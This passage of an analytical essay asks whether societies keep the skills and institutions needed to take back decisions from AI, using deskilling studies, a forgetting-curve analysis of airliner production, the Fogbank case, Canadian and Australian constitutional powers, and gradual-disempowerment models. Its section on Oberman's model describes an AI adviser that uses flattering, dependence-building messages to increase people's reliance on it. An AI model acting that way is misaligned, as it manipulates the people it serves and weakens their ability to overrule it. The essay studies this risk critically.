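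Casner and colleagues suspected that attention explains who keeps these mental skills. They asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5 per cent when it wasn't. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps pilots who follow what the computer is doing get some practice from it. But easily distracted people may also navigate worse whether or not they have spent years flying with automation.

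Pilots who said their refresher training included puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) includes the earlier baseline that Casner and colleagues lacked. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

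The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

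The finding drew a lot of attention and some caution. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes the computer scientist Catherine Menon, who called it the first real-world data that "might potentially indicate" deskilling in AI-assisted colonoscopy. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

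The main problem is that patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the confounding, and they lack data on how long doctors spent looking.

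Another of their figures adds to this doubt. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than before they had it. The difference could be chance. But a randomised trial had found that this AI system raises detection by about a fifth, so either the doctors had got worse even with its help, or fewer patients had adenomas.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation. These doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and did almost half of the later examinations without AI, so they were still in practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors still had the skill but weren't fully using it, and they might recover much faster than someone who had forgotten how to look.

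The evidence is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order. Such trials could separate the effect of AI from the effect of a change in patients.

### The habit of not overruling

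People can also lose control over an AI adviser while their skills stay as good as ever, if they stop disagreeing with it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person whose AI adviser can only talk. In each round, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. *Reliance* is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes from round to round:

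next reliance = (1 − *d*) × reliance + *g* × (1 − reliance)

Here *d* is the fraction of reliance that fades each round, and *g* is how strongly the adviser's message builds it. The message can only change behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so growth slows as reliance rises. If *g* is 0.01 and reliance starts at zero, reliance is 0.01 after one round and just under 0.02 after two. In the long run it approaches *g* ÷ (*g* + *d*).

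| Rounds | Reliance if *d* = 0 | Reliance if *d* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The table assumes that every message builds reliance. In Oberman's model, flattering or dependence-building messages build reliance, while a plain helpful answer has a *g* of zero. If the adviser switched to plain answers after 100 rounds, reliance would halve in about 69 rounds if *d* were 0.01 and would never fall if *d* were zero.

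Oberman defines a person's power as the outcome they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. To calculate it, one takes something the person might want, holds reliance at its current level, and finds the worst result that the adviser's messages could produce under each plan the person might follow. The plan with the best worst result gives the guaranteed value:

guaranteed value = max over plans (min over messages (value to the person))

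The person's power is the set of these values, one for each thing they might want. Heitzig and Potham's measure also concerns what people can achieve, but Oberman assumes the most hostile possible adviser, citing Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination as the reason.

In the paper's simplest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, they would always choose the hard task. When an adviser recommends the easy one, the person chooses it with a probability equal to their reliance on the adviser, so the guaranteed value per round is one minus reliance. In the paper's table, this value after 100 rounds is 0.37 if reliance never fades and 0.57 if it fades at 1 per cent a round.

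A kind adviser that always recommended the hard task would give the person the full value of 1 every round. The guarantee would still be only 0.37 or 0.57, because the person would be no better protected if the adviser changed.

Even low reliance can lead to large losses when one bad decision spoils later ones. In Oberman's example, a person looks about ten rounds ahead and bad advice redirects 5 per cent of their behaviour in each round. The mathematical upper limit on their loss is then half of what they could have secured, though the actual loss may be far smaller.

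The model is deliberately crude and leaves out some things that matter. Reliance doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, though real people often trust an adviser less after it has embarrassed them. The person also can't use advice to form a better plan of their own. Someone told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, but in the model they can only obey or carry on as before.

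More fundamentally, the person in the model can't decide to stop relying on the adviser. Reliance is modeled as the probability that they follow the advice in each round. Many defenders of the capacity view would say that someone who could break a habit of reliance by deciding to can still overrule the adviser. Whether people can break such a habit is an empirical question, and the doctors misled by wrong advice in Qazi and colleagues' trial are a discouraging example.

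Oberman illustrates growing reliance with a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions and, a year later, can't reconstruct the route alone. The example seems to combine two losses, the habit of checking directions and the skill of finding the way. The paper calls the loss of skill "atrophy" and notes that it would reduce what people can achieve on their own, but the model leaves it out by assuming that unaided ability stays constant.

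When the systems are suspended, underwriters have to judge loans themselves, so losing that skill matters far more than losing the habit of disagreeing with the systems. While the systems are running, a skilled reviewer who has lost that habit can't help catch drift. A bank could test the habit by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, and the skill by hiding the recommendations. It should do both, because a reviewer could pass either test and fail the other.

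### Enough practice to take over

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. The equivalent for lending is to have people decide some applications before they see the machine's recommendation. The meta-analysis gives only a rough idea of how much practice they need. If people lose half of their gains in accuracy over 6.5 months at a steady rate, they lose a quarter in just over three months, so a refresher every three months that fully restored the skill would keep them above three-quarters of those gains. Since mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones, a day a month would be more cautious. For 3,000 underwriters, that comes to 36,000 working days a year, or about 160 full-time jobs.

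Underwriters would also need to find out whether their judgments were right. A new loan may take years to go bad, so they would learn more quickly from old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. This works only for approved applications, since nobody knows whether a rejected farmer would have repaid. If the machines have been turning down most farms in a valley, the files will contain few examples of the loans that people most need to relearn to judge.

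The practice cases should vary, because refresher training seemed to do little to help pilots with strange instrument readings. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies instead. An underwriter might practise one month on an application with forged accounts and the next on a loan for a crop she has never financed. New staff have no old skill to recover, so the bank would have to let them decide real loans under supervision until they acquired one.

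None of these studies shows how fast a whole society loses the ability to take over. They report averages for individuals, but a country doesn't need its average underwriter to be good if a few hundred excellent ones can quickly retrain the rest. The meta-analyses also compare people with their own earlier performance, so they don't measure the skill a society loses as people leave the workforce. Over 30 years, retirement could remove nearly everyone who had ever judged a loan, even if none of them forgot anything. Monthly practice for underwriters wouldn't be enough to keep a country safe either, because organisations can lose the ability to use individual skills.

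## How unused powers fade in institutions

A country with thousands of good underwriters may still be unable to take lending back from machines, perhaps because the banks have thrown away the only records people could read, or because no court would enforce a suspension order. An unused power can lose its *legal validity*, so that courts would refuse to uphold it. People can lose the *expectation* that its holder will ever use it. An organisation can lose *know-how*, which includes its staff's skills and the routines that let them work together. It can also lose its *physical alternatives*, such as branches with desks for loan officers and software that runs without AI.

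Some of these losses take much longer to repair than others. Parliament could restore a lapsed power in a day, and fining one bank might make the other 39 take the regulator seriously again. Rebuilding a profession or a records system takes years. An auditor short of time should therefore examine the staff and equipment before the statute.

### Forgetting how to build an airliner

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) gives a precise measurement of fading know-how in an aircraft factory. It uses Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. At first the workers got faster, as economists would expect. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours per plane then rose again, even as the total number of TriStars Lockheed had built kept growing.

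Benkard explained this with a stock of experience that grows with every plane and drains away over time:

experience this month = *δ* × experience last month + planes built last month

Benkard estimated *δ* at 0.96. At that rate, 61 per cent of the stock survives a year (0.96¹²), and half is gone after about 17 months. Benkard also found that doubling the stock cut the labour per plane by 35 to 40 per cent. These figures imply that a factory idle for a year would need roughly 35 to 45 per cent more labour for its next plane.

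Forgetting fits the records better than other explanations do. Lockheed's machinists went on strike in late 1977, but the factory was building few planes at the time, and labour hours did not reach their later peak until March 1980. Adding forgetting to the standard learning model cut its squared error by more than three-quarters.

The rate may be specific to Lockheed. Output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, with layoffs in the slumps, and union seniority rules meant that a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs. Benkard can't separate the effect of this turnover from forgetting by individuals, so turnover may account for all of the loss. An underwriting department with steadier staff might keep its know-how longer. But Lockheed kept building TriStars throughout those years, whereas the lending country gave up nearly all human lending a decade ago. At Lockheed's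 rate, the country would have less than 1 per cent of its experience left. This extrapolates far beyond Benkard's data, but it is a good reason not to assume that ten years have done little harm.

### The warhead material that nobody could make

Some know-how is *tacit*, meaning that people learn it by working beside someone who has it and can't fully write it down. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could lose the practical skills needed to build nuclear weapons, and so could uninvent them. History offers some support for this. Soviet spies had obtained detailed descriptions of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed four years after the war to test a copy. The Soviet Union and Britain also had to build reactors and factories, so missing skills explain only part of their delays.

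The United States later lost some of this know-how by accident. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed more of a secret material called Fogbank to refurbish its W76 warheads, but the United States had last made it in the 1980s. The government had kept few records of the process, almost all the experts had left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

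NNSA saw the danger in 2000 and made a sensible plan to open a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and look into a substitute. But the factory opened a year late, and money for the pilot plant went to other weapons. NNSA dropped the substitute because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, although its review of an earlier project had warned staff not to assume they could repeat a past success. The final batches had problems in March 2007, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late.

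Better records might not have prevented this. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory about the lost knowledge. The old process had depended on an impurity in the raw material, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have recorded its role. Only an attempt to make the material was likely to reveal it.

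The problem cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix production and $23 million to develop a substitute after all. The other $24 million, more than a third of the total, kept another capacity from fading by keeping an idle assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice. NNSA said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old, in a statement reprinted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Center also published an argument that bad planning had done as much damage as lost skills. GAO's account supports this, since the factory opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed.

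The ability to make Fogbank was therefore recovered, and although the recovery was expensive, it accounted for only about 2 per cent of the programme's estimated cost. But eight years passed between the start of the programme and the first warhead. A regulator that has promised to restore human lending in 30 days could fail badly even if its country could eventually relearn everything.

Besides Fogbank, the country lost its ability to make pits, a key warhead component, when a plant closed in 1989, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2008). Some people would welcome such losses. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that to give up nuclear weapons for good, a country would have to unravel a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. A society that wants to keep a capacity could use the same list to decide what to protect.

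### Laws that outlast their use

Disuse alone often does not repeal a law. In 1818 an English court held that a man accused of murder could still demand trial by combat, although nobody had fought one for centuries. Parliament abolished the right the following year.

It is harder to say whether a disused constitutional power survives. Canada's constitution lets the federal government *disallow*, or annul, a provincial law within a year of receiving it. Federal governments have done this more than 110 times, most recently in 1943, when they annulled an Alberta law against leasing land to enemy aliens or Hutterites, a religious minority. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert argued in 2014 that the power had lapsed through *constitutional desuetude*, in which a power loses its political force, though the constitution's text stays the same, because politicians knowingly leave it unused for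 a long time and publicly repudiate it. Federal governments that object to a provincial law now go to court instead.

Dalwood (2024), in *Original Powers*, replies that politicians never repudiated disallowance as clearly as Albert's test requires. In 1971 the federal government offered to give it up if the provinces accepted a charter of rights. A decade later the provinces insisted on a clause letting them override parts of the charter, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau withdrew the offer. The negotiators knew they could abolish disallowance but kept it. Dalwood wants the federal government to use it against provincial laws that restrict the rights of transgender people.

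The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Albert accepts that the power is still in the text and theoretically usable, and Dalwood accepts that most scholars consider it obsolete. The expectation that anyone will use it has certainly faded, which makes trying politically riskier. A government willing to accept that risk would need only a cabinet order, because disallowance doesn't depend on a skill that anyone could have forgotten.

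Albert's test requires conscious disuse, but people can also lose a rule without noticing. Double Aspect's *Forget Me Not* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Leonid Sirota, argues that Canada is losing some unwritten constitutional rules through "institutional amnesia" and populist pressure. One of them governs who becomes prime minister when no party has a majority. Canada also once had a statute requiring new ministers to stand for re-election, which the legislature repealed. Sirota and an expert reviewer of his article had both mistaken it for an unwritten rule that people had stopped following.

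The override clause that the provinces won in 1981 shows that a power can come back. *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause* (Albert, 2018) treated it as another power that had fallen out of use and discussed how to revive it. Several provinces have used it since then. Global News' *Canadian teachers’ groups condemn use of notwithstanding clause* reports the groups' complaint that provinces are using it to end labour disputes more often than ever. In November 2026 the Supreme Court largely upheld a Quebec secularism law that relied on the clause, and CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) reported that the court also accepted Quebec's pre-emptive use of it. The judges disagreed about the clause's limits, and *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding* (Hartery, 2026) reports that three of them would have struck down the law under the charter's guarantee of sex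 equality. Still, politicians had turned a supposedly lapsed power into an ordinary tool in less than a decade, helped by the precedents Quebec had set by using the clause from the start.

### A dismissal in Canberra

The best counterexample to the idea that disuse destroys power is the dismissal of Australia's prime minister, Gough Whitlam, in November 1975. Whitlam's government had a majority in the lower house, but the Senate was blocking its budget. The governor-general, Sir John Kerr, who represented the Queen, dismissed him. No governor-general had dismissed a prime minister since federation in 1901, and many people doubted that one still could. The dismissal took effect immediately, and Kerr appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, in Whitlam's place. The Senate passed the budget that afternoon, and Fraser won the election in December.

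Nearly 75 years of disuse had barely weakened this power because using it required so little. Kerr only had to write a letter, and Fraser already had a party ready to govern. The governor of New South Wales had also set a state precedent by dismissing the premier in 1932.

The surprise even helped Kerr. If Whitlam had seen the dismissal coming, he might have asked the Queen to replace Kerr first, as Kerr feared. But because Whitlam didn't expect it, the power had done little to restrain him beforehand. On the capacity view, the governor-general had a form of control over prime ministers throughout those 75 years. If an unused power must shape behaviour to count as control, the governor-general probably had very little until the day Kerr used it.

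The lending regulator's power has more in common with Fogbank than with Kerr's letter.

| Power | Legal validity | Expectation of use | Know-how | Physical alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making Fogbank, in 2000 | Intact | High | Mostly lost | A pilot plant |
| Disallowing a provincial law in Canada, today | Disputed | Very low | Little needed | None needed |
| Dismissing Australia's prime minister, in 1975 | Disputed | Low | Little needed | An opposition ready to govern |
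| Suspending the 40 lending systems | Intact | Low after ten quiet years | Fading | Unknown without a drill |

Old powers keep their force when one person can use them with a signature, as the 1975 case shows. A suspension order also takes one signature, but carrying it out requires thousands of people to do skilled work that most of them gave up years ago.

### When using a power weakens it

Occasional use can help preserve a power by giving people a precedent and reminding everyone else that it exists. It can also create opposition. Canada's federal government disallowed 65 provincial laws between 1867 and 1896, and in 1887 several provincial premiers met and asked for the power to be removed. Kerr's dismissal of the prime minister divided Australia for years, and no governor-general has dismissed one since. That may be because the power has become too damaging to use, or because prime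 ministers are more careful to avoid provoking its use.

Using a power is most likely to preserve it when the use is small enough to succeed. In the lending country, a five-day suspension at two banks that ended smoothly would give staff practice and remind bankers that the regulator is serious. A national suspension that left farmers without money for seed could persuade parliament to abolish the power.

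Using a power can also reveal that it is weaker than people believed. Bankers may behave well because they believe the regulator has thousands of underwriters ready, even though half of the phone numbers on its register are out of date. A failed suspension would end that belief. Because a regulator in this position has a reason to avoid being tested, parliament has good reason to order the tests.

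### The country in year 11

Suppose the lending country had 10,000 trained underwriters when the AI systems took over, and that it would need 4,000 to provide a minimum service during a suspension. Each year 8 per cent of them retire or leave for good, and nobody replaces them. After *n* years the number left is

10,000 × 0.92ⁿ

After ten years there are 4,344, made up of the 3,000 on the standby register and 1,344 others. In year 11 the number falls to 3,996, and the country can no longer provide the minimum service, although the law has not changed.

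Year 11 would not stand out. The country loses 800 underwriters in the first year but only about 350 in the eleventh, so a graph of departures would look reassuring. The country could also lose its minimum service earlier, during the ten quiet years. If the number of loans and the need for staff both grow by 2 per cent a year, the shortage arrives in year 9. If only 70 per cent of trained underwriters could start work in time, it arrives in year 7.

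Replacing some of the people who leave makes a large difference.

| Policy | Trained underwriters after 10 years | After 20 years | First year below 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace nobody | 4,344 | 1,887 | 11 |
| Keep 1,000 human lending posts filled | 4,910 | 2,698 | 14 |
| Replace half of those who leave | 6,648 | 4,420 | 23 |
| Train 320 recruits every year | 6,606 | 5,132 | Never |
| Train 500 recruits every year | 7,879 | 6,958 | Never |

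The 320 recruits a year are enough because 8 per cent of 4,000 is 320, so the workforce shrinks towards 4,000 without falling below it. With 500 recruits a year, it levels off at 6,250.

If the banks keep people in charge of a tenth of all lending and always fill those 1,000 posts, the shortage begins only three years later. But the headcount understates the benefit, because those 1,000 people would judge real applications every day, using records and software shown to work without AI. If each could supervise three newcomers in an emergency, they could provide the minimum service indefinitely. The banks could also rotate people through the posts for two years each, which would train about 500 new underwriters a year and produce the result in the last line of the table. Those who had moved on would still need refresher practice.

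Lockheed's experience suggests some caution, because in Benkard's model a factory that builds at a tenth of its old rate ends up with a tenth of its old experience. Underwriters may lose less skill, since one in a small department can see as many applications each week as one in a large department. But a small department may never deal with a drought that hits a whole region, or learn how to share work among 40 banks.

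### Does delegation feed on itself?

So far the underwriters have left at a steady rate. Under the stronger theory of gradual disempowerment, delegation weakens people's capacity, which makes delegation harder to reverse and leads to more of it. In the lending country, banks that no longer need underwriters would stop training them. A suspension would then disrupt lending more, so the regulator would be less likely to order one, and the banks would have even less reason to keep people who could judge loans.

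Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models this claim in governments around 2049. *Policy myopia* is the habit of attending to visible crises while neglecting slow, hidden risks. In the scenario, AI systems that select which information gets attention make this habit worse. Emergencies use up money and experts, institutions hand more decisions to AI to keep up, and people lose the capacity to challenge the AI. The values built into the systems then stay fixed while people's values change.

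The central equation is

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − *δD*ₜ − *α*)

Here *C* is human decision-making capacity, *D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and *δ* is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity (a different quantity from Benkard's *δ*). The term *α* applies only in years when people leave their capacity unused. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09, so a government that delegated everything would lose 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year and half of it within four years. Another equation makes delegation rise as capacity falls, creating a feedback loop. In the baseline, capacity reaches a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Common remedies, such as formal channels for contesting AI decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years.

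The conclusion is largely built into the equation. It has no term for training, hiring or relearning, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. Sahoo varies the rates, finds that the point of no return always arrives, after anywhere from 8 to 50 years, and treats this as a sign of robustness. But no choice of positive rates could have produced a recovery. One of the paper's figures shows capacity recovering under a full package of reforms, but the published equation can't produce that recovery.

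Adding a recovery term to the model can stop the decline partway. If the government that loses 17 per cent a year also rebuilds 8.5 per cent of its original capacity each year, it settles at half of the original level. Further decline would require a reason why rebuilding stops when capacity gets low. Sahoo's reason is that institutions won't pay for it because AI systems offer better value. That is a plausible prediction about budgets and politics, but the equations don't establish it.

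The evidence for the rates is weak too. To support *α*, Sahoo cites *No Temporal Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory* as showing that people lose 10 to 20 per cent of complex mental skills a month without practice. That paper is about how people forget words over seconds.

The one historical test uses the US federal budget. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. The percentages can't be shares of all federal spending, which was nearly $3 trillion in 2007, but they may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. The dollar figures, if correct, show that spending fell in one country and didn't recover, but not that officials lost the ability to plan ahead or that AI was involved. Sahoo acknowledges that the test is limited by its reliance on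 a single country and by uncertain rates.

The paper is best read as a scenario that describes a worry precisely. Other evidence supports parts of the loop. The Lockheed and Fogbank cases make it credible that organisations lose know-how when they stop using it, even without AI. There is much less evidence that lost capacity leads back to more delegation. Canada's federal government left disputes over provincial laws to the courts and then found disallowance, its power to annul those laws, harder to use. This fits the pattern, but the government may have relied on the courts simply because they are better at settling such disputes.

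The Fogbank case is evidence against the loop. When officials found that they couldn't make the material, which the US Navy wanted for its warheads, they declared an emergency and spent money until they could. Losing a capacity can therefore prompt people to restore it, if the loss comes to light and somebody powerful needs the capacity back. Farmers who want human underwriters may have far less influence than the Navy, so drift in lending could continue uncorrected.

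Sahoo's remedies don't depend on the model being right. They include protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must deliberate on some important decisions themselves, on the grounds that deliberation is a public good that "atrophies through disuse". The human lending posts apply the same idea on a small scale. They are worth considering even if capacity fades slowly and can be fully recovered.

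### What would show a threshold

The country with 3,996 underwriters in year 11 has fallen below the minimum for a safe suspension, but it could recover by hiring four people. Beyond a point of no return, it couldn't rebuild even if it tried. Suppose only experienced underwriters can teach the job and the national training college needs 500 of them. If nobody replaces those who leave, the number falls below 500 in year 36. For the 25 years before that, a suspension would fail but the country could still rebuild. Even afterwards, it might bring in teachers from abroad.

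To find a real threshold, researchers would need to compare organisations that had lost different amounts of capacity and then tried to recover it. Suppose banks with 200, 100 and 50 underwriters left took 3, 6 and 12 months to restore human lending. Recovery would be slower with fewer staff, but there would be no sign of a threshold. If banks with fewer than 100 underwriters still had not restored human lending after five years of well-funded attempts, that would be good evidence of a threshold. The attempts matter because a bank that never tried may be unwilling, rather than unable, to restore it.

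Researchers would also have to show that lost capacity causes further delegation. Banks that lose underwriters usually delegate more, but both could happen because the AI has improved. A change in pension rules that led many underwriters at some banks to retire early would be a better test. Suppose those banks then handed more decisions to AI than similar banks with the same software, and didn't return to their old level of delegation when they could hire again. That would be good evidence that lost capacity and delegation reinforce each other.

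Sahoo suggests tracking how long experts stay in prevention jobs, how often people challenge AI recommendations, and whether institutions can still coordinate without AI. These figures could reveal a decline, but a steady decline wouldn't establish that there is a threshold. Sahoo also calls for more than 30 years of data from at least ten organisations. The lending regulator could start sooner, since its drills would reach all 40 banks in five years. It could record how many underwriters each bank had left and how long each took to restore human lending. It would then begin to see whether recovery slows gradually or suddenly fails.
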